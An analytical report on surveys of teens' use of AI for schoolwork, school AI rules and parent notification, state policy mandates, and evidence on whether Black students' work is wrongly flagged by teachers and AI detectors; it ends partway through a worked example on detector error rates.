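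Fifty-five percent of teens aged 15 to 18 checked, compared with 35 percent of those aged 13 and 14. The younger group probably had only about 135 members, so this 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 12 points, which means the gap is real but its size is uncertain. Teens whose parent had used generative AI were also more likely to check (53 percent) than those whose parent never had (36 percent).

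Some of the 43 percent may have had nothing to verify, because not every output needs checking. Madden and colleagues give the example of a creative illustration for a presentation. A list of possible essay topics doesn't need checking either, since it can't be wrong in the way a date can.

Of the students who used AI for schoolwork, 39 percent had noticed a problem or inaccuracy in its output, and another 25 percent were not sure. These figures don't measure how often AI was wrong in 2024, because a student has to know the subject or look the answer up to notice a mistake, and students tend to use AI on subjects they don't yet know. The remaining third or so may have received accurate answers or missed the errors.

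### The August 2026 schoolwork survey

The newest detailed figures come from Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), which the Youth AI Safety Institute released on 18 August. NORC surveyed 1,017 teens aged 13 to 17, in English only, between 30 April and 14 May 2026. It drew 682 from its probability panel and 335 from an opt-in panel, a much larger opt-in share than in 2024. The margin of error is ±4.3 points, about the same as for a simple random sample of 520. The six funders named in the report are foundations and private donors, and none is an AI company.

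Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* reports that 70 percent of teens use AI for schoolwork. NORC derived this figure from a questionnaire in which teens first read that schoolwork included use in the classroom, and that an AI tool was "a website or app that simulates human intelligence" to do things such as solve problems or generate content. They then ticked the kinds of tool they used for schoolwork from a list with named examples, or ticked that they used none.

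| Kind of tool | Users for schoolwork | All teens (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-purpose tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok | 68% | 48% |
| Reading or writing assistants, such as Grammarly | 41% | 29% |
| Research tools, such as Perplexity or NotebookLM | 31% | 22% |
| Image or video generators | 20% | 14% |
| Tutors, such as Khanmigo | 14% | 10% |
| AI characters or companions | 9% | 6% |

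The report lists 665 users, or 65 percent of the sample, so weighting seems to have raised the headline figure by nearly 5 points.

When stuck on schoolwork, only about one teen in five turned first to AI, even counting both the 10 percent who usually began with an AI app or tool and the 12 percent who began with a search engine with an AI summary available. Another 26 percent usually began by asking a teacher or parent, 25 percent by trying to work the problem out and 14 percent by asking a friend.

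NORC did not ask whether teens had their teacher's permission the last time they used AI for schoolwork, or whether they checked AI's answers against other sources. This survey therefore doesn't update the 2024 figures on either point.

### Does getting an answer mean handing off critical thinking?

NORC asked users how they used AI for schoolwork and let them choose as many answers as applied. Common Sense Media sorted six of the possible answers into two groups.

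| Way of using AI | Users for schoolwork |
|---|---|
| **Any use to get an answer** | **63%** |
| Get an answer and fix or improve it from their own knowledge | 35% |
| Get an answer and rewrite it to sound like them | 31% |
| Get an answer and use it as it is | 25% |
| **Any use for help without a direct answer** | **77%** |
| Generate first ideas or find a way to start | 45% |
| Check their own finished answer | 43% |
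| Get feedback on an answer they wrote first | 40% |

Common Sense Media's press release, *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), describes the 63 percent as using AI "in ways that offload critical thinking". Offloading means letting a tool do mental work that a person would otherwise do. NORC didn't ask teens about critical thinking here, so the label is an interpretation, and it fits some of the three answers in the first group better than others.

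The label fits best for the 25 percent who use an answer as it is, or about 18 percent of all teens. Rewriting an answer to sound like oneself takes some effort, but only on style and perhaps on hiding where the answer came from. The label is weakest for fixing or improving an answer, because finding the faults in a chatbot's paragraph takes critical thinking. "The Dawn of the AI Era" calls this option "more benign", but argues that even here the AI does the work of arriving at an answer before the student engages with it.

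Between 31 and 56 percent of users took an answer as it was or rewrote it, depending on how far those two groups overlap. The rest of the 63 percent, 7 to 32 percent of users, reported only fixing or improving answers. If the label doesn't fit this last group, "nearly two-thirds" is too high, and the true share could be less than a third.

The report's argument also assumes that students who get an answer from AI haven't already tried the problem. Fowler makes this assumption explicit in *AI isn't just doing students' homework. It's doing their thinking*, an article for Common Sense Media, which says that the 63 percent use AI "to get answers rather than working their own way to them". The survey question didn't cover what students had done beforehand. A student who struggles with an equation for twenty minutes before asking for the solution would be in the 63 percent, as would one who never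 read the problem. NORC also didn't ask how often students got answers from AI.

The sorting could also understate how much thinking the second group hands off to AI. Common Sense Media counts brainstorming as help without a direct answer, but warns in its report that starting with AI's ideas may weaken a student's ability to generate their own. If offloading depends on who has the first idea, a student who asks AI for an essay's argument and then writes it up has offloaded more thinking than one who corrects an AI draft.

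The two groups overlap heavily. Since 63 and 77 percent add up to 140, at least 40 percent of users did both, and at most 23 percent used AI only to get answers. Fowler also points out that the same teen may ask a chatbot for feedback one day and take a paragraph from it on another. Murphy (2026), in *Is AI Helping Kids Think or Thinking for Them?*, a Common Sense Media newsletter, advises parents to find out where in the process their child uses AI and whether the child can explain the finished work. A parent would learn more from those questions than from the label. A survey of habits can't show whether any of these uses harms learning.

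### Blocked tools and personal devices

Among teens who used AI for schoolwork, 44 percent had found an AI tool blocked on a school network or school-issued device. Of those, 59 percent used a personal device to access AI instead. That is about 26 percent of teens who used AI for schoolwork, or 18 percent of all teens. The 59 percent figure has a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points because only about 290 teens had found a tool blocked.

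Common Sense Media calls this getting "around the block" and cites it in its press release as evidence that bans don't seem to be closing safety gaps. But some students who switch devices may have their teachers' permission, since a school may block a chatbot because of its privacy terms or minimum age while teachers still allow students to use it at home.

The figures also can't show how well blocks work, because they leave out students who found ChatGPT blocked and gave up on AI for schoolwork. Those students aren't users, so they aren't in the 44 percent. The questionnaire's instructions had non-users skip two other questions but not this one, so Common Sense Media probably has their answers, and publishing them would allow a fairer test of blocks.

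### Pew's figure and what teens think of their classmates

In autumn 2025, Pew Research Center asked teens aged 13 to 17 whether they had ever used chatbots to get help with schoolwork, and 54 percent had. Ten percent of all teens said they did all or most of their schoolwork with that help, 21 percent did some and 23 percent did a little, while 45 percent did not use chatbots for school. The share who did all or most of their schoolwork with chatbots was 20 percent in households earning under $30,000 a year and 7 percent in those earning $75,000 or more.

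Forty-eight percent of teens had used a chatbot to research a topic, 43 percent to solve a maths problem and 35 percent to edit something they had written.

Pew also asked teens how often they thought students at their school used chatbots to cheat. Fifty-nine percent said at least somewhat often, including 34 percent who said extremely or very often. Small (2026), in *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now ‘Normal’*, words this finding in a way that readers could easily take to mean that 59 percent of teens cheat. The figure is the share of teens who think cheating happens regularly, and many students at one school could have the same few classmates in mind. Because Pew's question is about other people's conduct, it can't fill the gap left by the 2024 question about permission.

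### How much of the rise from 40 to 70 percent is real

Several changes in the question would have raised the 2026 figure even if teens had behaved as they did in 2024. NORC counted writing assistants, which some teens in 2024 may not have thought of as generative AI, and reminded teens to include work done in class. It also listed familiar products, which prompts memory better than a yes-or-no question about "generative AI". Another change would have lowered the figure. The 2024 question covered anyone who had ever used AI for an assignment, while the 2026 question covered only current use, which would leave out some teens who had tried it once and stopped.

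The comparison is again closer for chatbots. The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) gives an earlier Pew result for 2024, when Pew asked only about ChatGPT.

| Survey | What the question covered | Any AI for schoolwork | Chatbots for schoolwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 survey | Generative AI, ever used | 40% | about 25% |
| Pew, 2024 | ChatGPT only | not asked | 26% |
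| Pew, autumn 2025 | Chatbots, ever used | not asked | 54% |
| August 2026 schoolwork survey | AI tools used now | 70% | about 48% |

The 25 percent is 63 percent of the 40 percent, and the 48 percent is 68 percent of the 70 percent. The two figures for 2024 agree closely although they come from different organisations. The last two are also fairly close. The 2026 figure is probably lower because it covers only current use and NORC separately listed AI tutors, many of which are chatbots.

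Based on these shares, the 40 percent in 2024 consisted of about 25 points from teens who had used a chatbot and 15 from those who had used only other tools. In 2026, the 70 percent consisted of about 48 points from the first group and 22 from the second. Chatbot users therefore account for about 23 points of the 30-point rise, with a sampling error of about 5 points in either direction. That part of the rise is probably real, since both surveys named ChatGPT and Gemini as examples. The other 7 points could easily come from the wording, because the other tools were mostly search in 2024 but a mixture that included writing assistants in 2026.

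The safest comparison over time is that the share of American teens using chatbots for schoolwork roughly doubled in two years, from about a quarter to about half. The 70 percent figure is reasonable for use of any AI tool in 2026, as long as anyone quoting it mentions that it includes programs such as Grammarly.

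## Finding out whether schools have rules and tell parents

In spring 2024, half of teens knew of no general position their teachers took on AI. A school can have a policy that its teachers never mention, so Ipsos also asked teens and parents whether, as far as they knew, the school had rules for using generative AI.

| Does the school have rules? | Teens | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 35% | 16% |
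| No | 27% | 24% |
| Not sure | 37% | 60% |

These answers measure what families knew about school rules. Ipsos didn't contact schools or read their handbooks, and a national sample has too few families from any one school to check their answers against each other. If a school covered AI in a single assembly, its students could still give every answer listed in the table.

Madden and colleagues point out in a footnote that they didn't ask what the rules were, so some of the 35 percent of teens who reported rules may have been allowed to use AI for certain tasks. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of schools that restricted AI. Teens aged 15 to 18 were more likely to report rules than those aged 13 and 14 (39 percent versus 30 percent), and teens with a college-educated parent were more likely to report them than other teens (42 percent versus 30 percent). The schools of these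 teens may have set rules sooner, or the teens may have paid more attention to them.

One of the report's headings combines teens who said their schools have no rules with those who weren't sure, about 6 in 10 in total. This hides a practical difference, because a school without rules has to write some, while a school whose students are unsure may only have to explain the rules it already has.

### What schools told parents

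Eighty-three percent of parents said their child's school had not communicated with them about generative AI. Ten percent had heard how the school would use it in the classroom, 4 percent had heard about a ban, and 3 percent had heard something else.

Among parents whose teen said the school had rules, 66 percent (give or take about 6 points) had still heard nothing from the school, compared with 91 percent of parents whose teen said there were no rules.

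In about 35 of every 100 families, the teen knew of rules. The parent had heard from the school in about 12 of those families and had heard nothing in about 23. Among the other 65 families, only 4 or 5 parents had heard from the school. Schools that wrote to parents may also have told students, or some teens may have learned about the rules from a message sent home.

The 83 percent figure depends on parents' memories. A parent who deleted the school's email unread would probably say that the school had not been in touch, so more schools may have tried than the figure suggests. Parents without a college degree were more likely to say they had heard nothing (89 percent, compared with 77 percent of parents with a degree). In its two 2026 surveys on AI, Common Sense Media asked only young people about school communication, so those surveys don't update the parents' figure.

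### Two errors in the report's conclusion

Readers who skip to the conclusion of *The Dawn of the AI Era* will find two statements about rules that don't match the results.

According to the conclusion, "more than one-third of teens" say their school does not yet have rules, but the actual figure is 27 percent. The writers probably mistakenly used the figure for teens who weren't sure, which is 37 percent.

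The conclusion also says that Black parents and teens were more likely to report that their schools had rules. A finding in the body of the report suggests the opposite, since 34 percent of Black teens said their school had no rules, compared with 22 percent of Latino teens. These could both be true if fewer Black teens were unsure, but Madden and colleagues publish no figures showing that Black teens or their parents reported rules more often. They may have been thinking of the finding that 17 percent of Black teens' parents had heard from the school about how it would use AI in class, compared with 8 percent of White teens' parents.

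The 12-point gap between Black and Latino teens has a margin of error of about 9 points, so its size is uncertain too. Anyone writing about rules would do better to quote the figures in the body of the report than to use its conclusion.

### Awareness of rules in 2026

Far more teens now know of rules. In the August 2026 schoolwork survey, Common Sense Media asked teens which of several statements best described their school:

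- 33 percent were allowed to use AI and understood the rules.
- 23 percent said the school banned AI.
- 10 percent had heard there were rules but didn't know what they were.
- 6 percent were allowed to use AI but didn't understand the rules.
- 19 percent weren't sure.
- 9 percent said the school didn't seem to have any rules.

The first four answers, which all imply that rules exist, total 72 percent, about twice the 35 percent in 2024. The share reporting no rules fell from 27 to 9 percent, and the share who weren't sure fell from 37 to 19 percent.

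The change in wording could account for some of this fall. In 2024, a teen whose school banned AI might have said that it had no rules for how AI "can be used". If every such teen had answered that way, the comparable 2026 figure for "no rules" would be 32 percent, and there would have been no fall. But most people would call a ban a rule, so much of the fall is probably real.

Common Sense Media's headline is that 35 percent of teens don't understand their school's rules. That figure combines the 10, 6 and 19 percent groups. More than half of these teens, the 19 percent, chose "I'm not sure", and some of those may go to schools with no rules.

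Even a clear school policy may not determine what a student can do in a particular class. Fifty-two percent of teens said most of their teachers had similar rules about AI, while 28 percent said the rules varied a lot between teachers.

### Teaching about AI as well as rules

AI literacy means knowing how AI works, where it goes wrong and how to use it safely. In 2024, 37 percent of teens had had a class discussion or lesson about generative AI, 53 percent had not, and 10 percent weren't sure.

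The results of the two 2026 surveys seem to conflict on what has happened since. In the spring 2026 AI census, SSRS asked whether "your school or a teacher" had communicated about three topics during the school year. Among all children aged 9 to 17, 73 percent had heard what they should and shouldn't use AI for in schoolwork, 56 percent how to use it safely, and 51 percent how to tell whether its information is accurate. The August survey, sent to teens about six weeks after the census, included a question about what a teacher had "ever discussed in class".

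| Topic | Census, teens only (approximate) | August survey |
|---|---|---|
| When to use AI for schoolwork | 83% | 44% |
| How to use AI safely | 62% | 30% |
| How to tell if AI's information is accurate | 58% | 26% |

(The census figures for teens combine its results for ages 13 to 15 and 16 to 17, in proportion to the number of years in each group.)

The August survey's figures are about half the census's, even though it asked about "ever" and the census asked about a single school year. This is probably because the census counted more kinds of communication, including a line in the handbook or a notice on a school laptop, which aren't class discussions. The August survey also had teens tick topics on a list, and people tend to tick fewer items than they would agree to if asked about each one separately. The census is the better source for how many teens have received some message about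 AI, and the August survey is better for how many remember a teacher talking about it. In both, rules come up much more often than safety or accuracy.

The best-known figure from the August survey is that only 27 percent of teens have had a teacher explain what AI is and how it works. Common Sense Media describes this figure correctly in its press release, but its web page for the survey gives 27 percent as the figure for using AI safely, which is 30 percent in the full report. A heading in the full report also says that 73 percent of teens are missing out on "key AI literacy conversations". Those teens had not had a teacher explain what AI is and how it works, but some of them may have discussed accuracy or safety.

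Children's answers to a quiz in the census suggest why accuracy deserves more time. Forty-two percent believed AI can tell true things from false ones, 35 percent said it can't, and the rest didn't know. The quiz statement is blunt, since chatbots now get many facts right, but a child who fully accepts it has little reason to check an answer.

Most parents want schools to teach responsible AI use. Child Trends' *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI* (2026) describes a survey of 720 parents and other caregivers of 12- to 18-year-olds, conducted in December 2025 through NORC's probability panel. About 58 percent wanted schools to work responsible AI use into all classes, although most of that group wanted it only "in limited ways". Another 29 percent wanted it only in certain classes, such as computer science, and 13.5 percent didn't want schools to teach it.

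Parents can want lessons about AI without liking it. In the same survey, 34 percent thought AI would help their child's education in the long run and 36 percent thought it would do harm, a difference well within the margin of error. More parents ranked cheating and plagiarism as their top worry than any other issue, including privacy and damage to learning. A lesson on what counts as honest use would therefore address that worry.

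Some states have begun to require lessons on AI. According to FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026), Alabama will require a computer science course that includes AI for high school graduation, starting with the class of 2032, and Utah will require a digital skills course with AI literacy in grade 7 or 8.

### Guidance for teachers

Teachers often lack guidance themselves. GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026) reports that 85 percent of teachers surveyed by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, had used AI in the 2024–25 school year, but only about half had received any training or information about it from someone at their school. In a Gallup and Walton Family Foundation survey released in May 2026 and cited by K-12 Dive, 82 percent of teachers had received no formal guidance on using AI in their jobs.

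The two results are compatible, because informal tips from a colleague would count as information but not as formal guidance. Both surveys asked about teachers' own preparation, so neither shows how many districts have rules for students. Still, a teacher with no guidance will find it hard to explain a school policy, which may be one reason rules vary between classrooms.

### States that require school AI policies

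By October 2025, 34 states and Puerto Rico had issued guidance on AI in schools, according to a count in K-12 Dive. State guidance doesn't necessarily require districts to act, but at least eight states now require them to adopt policies or rules on AI.

K-12 Dive lists six of them: Idaho, Maryland, Ohio, Oklahoma, Tennessee and Virginia. The Education Commission of the States (2026), which tracks school legislation, adds Arkansas, where a 2025 law covers all public bodies, including school districts. *K-12 AI Policy Compared* (Kessler, 2026) explains that Florida's State Board of Education joined them in September 2026.

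| State | What districts must do | Deadline or year of law |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | Adopt a policy on AI in teaching and assignments, and report it to the state along with how they enforce it | Start of 2024–25 school year |
| Arkansas | Define authorised uses of AI and have an employee make any final decision | 2025 law |
| Ohio | Adopt a policy on AI | 1 July 2026 |
| Maryland | Adopt a policy in line with state guidance and appoint an AI coordinator | Autumn 2026 |
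| Idaho | Adopt a policy on generative AI in line with a state framework | 2026 law |
| Virginia | Adopt and enforce policies that follow state guidance | 2026 law |
| Florida | Add AI requirements to their internet safety policies | 1 July 2027 |
| Oklahoma | Adopt a written policy on approved and prohibited uses, data and openness with families | Before the 2027–28 school year |

California isn't on the list. It published a detailed model policy in June 2026, but districts can adopt it, change it, write their own or do nothing.

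These requirements vary greatly in how much they specify. Kessler writes that Ohio's law requires a policy but leaves nearly all its contents to local boards. Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *Department releases model policy for artificial intelligence in education* (2026) describes the department's template, which districts can use as written. A board could therefore meet the deadline by adopting the template at one meeting, and its students might still answer "not sure" when surveyed about whether their school has rules.

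Florida and Oklahoma do more to involve parents. *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission* (Saunders, 2026) reports that Florida parents must opt in before students at public and charter schools interact directly with AI teaching tools. In Oklahoma, parents can opt their child out, and districts must tell families every year which AI tools they use and what student data those tools collect. Both rules would inform many parents who had heard nothing about AI from schools in 2024. But a parent can approve a tool without learning whether their child may use ChatGPT for homework.

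Parents who want to know whether a school has rules on AI will usually get a firmer answer by asking for the written policy and the date the board adopted it than by asking whether the school "has rules". Maryland parents can also ask for the district's AI coordinator.

The date of a school's AI policy matters because policies change quickly. In Los Angeles, a parent relying on last year's handbook would miss a new restriction. The school district lets students aged 13 and over use approved AI tools once they have completed a digital citizenship course and acknowledged its responsible-use policy. But *AI restrictions spread as K-12 school year begins* (Wickham, 2026) reports that the district has restricted students' access since the start of the 2026–27 school year while it reviews its safeguards.

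### What a usable rule contains

A student writing an essay needs to know which uses of AI are allowed for it, and can't learn that from a rule like "use AI responsibly." A usable rule covers five points, most of which are based on current state or district requirements.

- **Permitted uses, by assignment.** Oklahoma policies must cover both approved and prohibited uses in teaching. Listing them on each assignment also solves the problem of rules that vary between teachers, because students no longer have to remember who allows what.
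- **Disclosure.** Students should know whether to report their use of AI, and in how much detail. FutureEd's summary of what Oklahoma policies must cover doesn't mention this, so a school there may have to add it.
- **Approved tools.** Ohio's model policy recommends that districts cover privacy, agreements with vendors and outside AI tools, according to Kiowa County Press' *As AI use in schools grows, lawmakers and districts scramble*. Students need the resulting list of tools, with any age limits.
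- **What happens on suspicion.** Oklahoma bars schools from using AI as the primary basis for grading, discipline and other high-stakes decisions. A rule should say what evidence the teacher will look at and how the student can respond.
- **Notice to parents.** Oklahoma's yearly list of tools is a minimum. Parents also need to know what their child may do with them.

### One essay under such a rule

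Suppose a ninth-grade class in Oklahoma has two weeks in autumn 2027 to write an 800-word essay on what caused the Dust Bowl, the dust storms that ruined farms there in the 1930s. Every district in the state must have a written policy by then. The teacher could put the following on the assignment sheet.

| Part of the rule | What the sheet says |
|---|---|
| Permitted | After writing your own outline, you may ask a chatbot what you have left out. |
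| Not permitted | AI may not write or reword any sentence you hand in. |
| Tools | Use only the chatbot on the district's list. If your family has opted out, I will comment on your outline instead, and you will lose no marks. |
| Disclosure | At the end, say which tool you used, what you asked and what you changed. |
| Suspicion | If I have doubts, I will ask to see your drafts and talk with you about the essay before I decide anything. |
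| Parents | This sheet goes home on the first day. |

One student writes an outline, asks the district's chatbot what is missing, and adds a paragraph on falling wheat prices. She has followed the rule, and two sentences at the end of her essay are enough to disclose how she used the chatbot. A classmate pastes his finished draft into ChatGPT at home and hands in the smoother version. He has broken the rule, even if every idea is his own, because AI reworded his sentences and ChatGPT isn't on the district's list of allowed tools.

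A third student types "Dust Bowl causes" into Google and reads the AI summary above the links. The sheet has no rule on whether that counts as using AI. The teacher should add one, for example that students may read search summaries but must open and cite the source pages.

If the teacher suspects the classmate, she asks for his earlier drafts and has him explain his argument. He can probably explain it well, since it is his, but the drafts would show that the wording changed all at once. She might also run the essay through an AI detector, which estimates whether AI wrote a text. Detectors generally use AI themselves, so on a plain reading of Oklahoma's law, the school couldn't discipline him based mainly on a detector's score. It could act on the drafts and what he says about them.

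His parents will have had the sheet for two weeks by then. They can still disagree about whether rewording deserves a penalty, as many parents and teens do, but they won't learn about the rule and the accusation on the same day.

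## Testing the finding that Black teens' work is wrongly flagged as AI-made

In the 2024 survey, 20 percent of Black teens said a teacher had wrongly flagged their schoolwork as made by generative AI, compared with 10 percent of Latino teens and 7 percent of White teens. This is the most serious finding about schools in *The Dawn of the AI Era*, but the 20 percent amounts to only about 37 teenagers.

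### Who answered the question

Madden and colleagues describe the group these percentages are based on in three ways. In the text, they give the overall 10 percent as a share of "all teens". In the note under the chart, they describe the group as 771 teens whose teachers mostly do or mostly don't allow generative AI. For another part of the same question, they describe it as teens whose teachers had talked to the class about allowing or restricting generative AI.

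The 771 teens who were asked this question can't be "all teens", because 1,045 took part in the survey. The chart's description doesn't fit either, because only 49 percent of teens, or about 510, said their teachers mostly allowed AI or mostly did not. Adding the 23 percent who weren't sure what their teachers allowed brings the total to about 750, close enough to 771 that weighting could explain the difference. Ipsos therefore probably asked everyone except teens whose teachers had never mentioned AI, though only Common Sense Media or Ipsos could confirm this.

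If it is right, the 10 percent figure is too high for all teens. The figure would be about 7 percent if nobody in the group Ipsos skipped had had work wrongly flagged. That assumption is fairly safe, since a teacher who calls an essay AI-made has mentioned AI.

People who read about the finding elsewhere may not learn any of this. Axios repeated it without giving the survey base. The headline of Klein (2024), *Black Students Are More Likely to Be Falsely Accused of Using AI*, presents what teens reported as fact. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), a research paper on detectors, gives matching figures but dates the survey to 2023.

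### Whether chance could explain the gap

Madden and colleagues don't give the size of each group in this base. If each group made up about the same share of the 771 as of the whole sample, the numbers were roughly these:

| Group | Teens asked (estimate) | Yes | Not sure | No | Range for "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 185 | 20% | 13% | 68% | 13 to 27% |
| Latino | 220 | 10% | 23% | 66% | 5 to 15% |
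| White | 300 | 7% | 13% | 79% | 4 to 10% |

The ranges are 95 percent margins of error that use the design effect of the whole sample.

The 13-point gap between Black and White teens has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the real gap could be from 5 to 21 points. Comparing three groups on each of the question's seven parts takes 21 tests, and the gap remains statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for all of them. The ratio is much less certain than the existence of a gap, because "more than twice as likely" could be as low as one and a half times or as high as five times.

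The evidence for a gap between Black and Latino teens is weaker. The gap is 10 points, with a margin of error of about 8, and it fails the stricter test. The "not sure" answers weaken the evidence further. About two-thirds of each group said no teacher had wrongly flagged their work, and the groups differ only in how the rest split between "yes" and "not sure". If teachers had wrongly flagged the work of many of the unsure Latino teens, the two groups would look alike.

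Careless answers from opt-in respondents could have widened the gap between Black and White teens, but they are unlikely to have created it. If opt-in respondents made up a fifth of the Black teens, and the other Black teens reported wrongful flagging at the same rate as White teens, about 72 percent of those opt-in respondents would have had to report it to produce the gap.

### What the teens could not prove

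Ipsos relied on teens' own reports that the flags were wrong. A student who had used AI and denied it to a teacher might also deny it in a survey, especially with a parent in the room. False denials would inflate the figures for every group. They would explain the racial gap only if Black teens made them more often, and the survey contains no evidence of that.

A student and her teacher can also disagree honestly. If she writes an essay herself and has a chatbot correct the grammar, she may say that AI didn't create it, while her teacher may see a page of AI wording.

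The question also did not cover what happened after work was flagged, which could have been a remark in the margin, a zero or a referral to the principal. Madden and colleagues suggest that detectors and teachers' use of them "may be exacerbating existing discipline disparities", but they did not ask whether anyone was disciplined.

### Software or suspicion

Of every 100 teens who answered, 29 said a teacher had put their writing through an AI detector, and 10 said their work had been wrongly flagged as AI-made. About 7 of those 10 were among the 29 who knew of a check. So about 24 percent of the teens who knew of a check reported a wrong flag (7 of 29), compared with about 4 percent of the others (3 of 71).

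This is weaker evidence against detectors than it looks, because part of the link comes from how students learn that a detector was used. They often find out when a teacher confronts them with the result, while students whose essays pass may never hear about it. The two answers may also concern different essays or different teachers. 27 percent of the teens with wrongly flagged work said no teacher had put their writing through a detector. Their teachers either relied on their own judgement or didn't mention the software.

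Teachers' judgement could be biased as well as mistaken. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) notes that schools suspend Black students at higher rates than White students and are more likely to punish them harshly for subjective reasons, such as "disruptive behavior". Deciding that an essay "doesn't sound like" its author is just as subjective. Biased suspicion is therefore plausible, but this evidence is about discipline in general, not AI.

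People are also poor at spotting AI writing. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) had five admissions officers judge up to 100 essays each, half of them AI-written according to the detector GPTZero. When the officers thought an essay was more likely AI than human, GPTZero also classified it as AI-written 68 percent of the time. If GPTZero was right, about a third of the essays they suspected were written by humans, even though half of all the essays were AI-written.

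Black teens also reported more AI in their lessons. Twenty-seven percent said a teacher had asked them to put their writing into an AI tool for help with editing or organising it, compared with 11 percent of White teens and 13 percent of Latino teens. A different teacher might then flag the work, but this probably explains only part of the gap. If teens whose teachers had asked for this were 25 percentage points more likely than others to have work wrongly flagged, the 16-point difference between Black and White teens in being asked would account for 4 points of the 13-point gap in wrongful flagging (0.16 × 25).

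Heavier use of AI might also explain the finding. Pew Research Center found in autumn 2025 that Black teens were more likely than White teens to do all or most of their schoolwork with chatbots (Word In Black, 2026). When students use AI for more of their work, teachers have more to suspect, and the honest disagreement described above can arise more often. But Latino teens in the 2024 survey were more likely than White teens to have used AI on assignments, and their rate of wrongly flagged work was only slightly higher.

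Groups may also differ in what they report. A teen who has seen schools treat Black students unfairly may be more likely to remember a teacher's remark, or quicker to recognise it as an accusation. Nobody can separate these possibilities with one survey question.

Later surveys have neither confirmed nor refuted the finding. Common Sense Media reported nothing about wrongly flagged work in its August 2026 schoolwork survey. The Center for Democracy & Technology found that one in five students said they or someone they knew had been accused without proof of cheating with AI, or accused and later cleared, according to K-12 Dive. Many of those students could be describing the same classmate, so the figure isn't a rate of false accusation, and K-12 Dive doesn't break it down by race.

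Taylor McGee of Christopher Newport University read the 2024 finding and designed a two-year study to investigate its cause, according to Hashemzadeh's *Why are Black students more likely to be falsely accused*. McGee and Kendrick Davis of the University of Southern California will survey and interview current and trainee teachers in Virginia and Los Angeles to examine how they identify AI-made work and whether implicit bias affects their evaluations. McGee also plans to look at bias in AI detectors.

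### How accurate detectors are

Many early detectors measured perplexity, or how surprising a text's words are. Language models tend to choose likely words, so these detectors treated predictable text as a sign of AI. People writing in a second language also tend to use common words, and some detectors mistook their writing for AI text.

In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on a small set of essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 percent of the essays on average, a figure that Fortune (2026) was still quoting in July 2026. One detector flagged nearly 98 percent, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025). *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) reports that the rate was below 10 percent for essays by native speakers. The detectors tested are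 now more than three years old, and *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) cites later work in which carefully built detectors were not necessarily biased against non-native writers.

The best commercial detectors now make far fewer errors on purely human text. Isley and colleagues ran two of them on applications to an American master's programme from the three years before applicants could have used ChatGPT. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8 percent of applicants, and Pangram from 0.3 percent, although each applicant had submitted about five essays. The researchers found no higher rate among international applicants or those who had taken an English test.

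Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions of the AI detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026 on 495 passages that professional writers had published before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, though with a sample of this size their true error rates could still be as high as about 0.6 percent. Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4 percent, and 16 of those were from fiction.

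A teacher who picks a detector from a web search may get much worse results. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78 percent of human text. Pangram was the only detector tested that kept wrong flags to 0.5 percent or less without losing accuracy. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 detectors on academic English by non-native writers and found wrong-flag rates from 0 to 100 percent. A claim that AI detectors are accurate or useless therefore means little without the product's name.

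None of these tests from 2025 and 2026 used the work of 14-year-olds. Applicants to a master's programme and published novelists write differently from ninth-graders, so a low error rate on the adults' work may not hold for the students' work.

The closest test of racial bias did use school essays. Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, ran four openly available detectors on thousands of essays from a standardised writing assessment, labelled by the student's race. The most accurate, Desklib, recognised 87 percent of Black students' essays as human and 86 percent of White students'. The other three also did at least as well on Black students' essays, though two of them failed to recognise most human essays from either group. (These figures treat the paper's "recall" as the share of human texts that a detector recognised, which fits its explanation of the risk to students.)

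The result changed with dialect. On short informal posts, all four detectors recognised fewer texts in African American English than in standard American English. Desklib recognised 20 percent of the African American English texts and 35 percent of the standard ones. Most school essays are more formal than social media posts, so this may matter little for a history essay but more for a personal narrative or a discussion-board post. Basu and colleagues work for Superhuman, which makes Grammarly, and did not test the leading commercial detectors.

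So there is little evidence that detectors make more errors on Black students' formal essays, which weakens detector bias as an explanation for the 2024 gap. But teachers may have used different detectors in 2023 and 2024 than the ones in these tests, and the survey didn't ask which ones they used.

Detectors flag human writing more often when it has been lightly edited with AI. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), researchers had a language model make extremely minor changes to human texts. Pangram then classed 43 percent of them as AI, and GPTZero classed 65 percent. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged more of the lightly edited abstracts than GPTZero did, at 64 to 80 percent compared with 38 to 49 percent. Whether such a flag is an error depends on the assignment. If the teacher allowed AI to correct grammar, a student may be wrongly accused even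 though the detector correctly identified AI use.

Garland (2026) argues in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that better engineering can't eliminate false accusations, because a detector given a single text can't compare it with how the student normally writes. Some students naturally write like a chatbot, so any detector strict enough to flag that style will also flag them. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how many such students there are. The tests on adult writers suggest that the number can be small, but these students may be wrongly flagged on essay after essay.

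### Why a low error rate still produces wrong accusations

Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays, and AI wrote 100 of them. A detector catches 80 percent of the AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Written by the student | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

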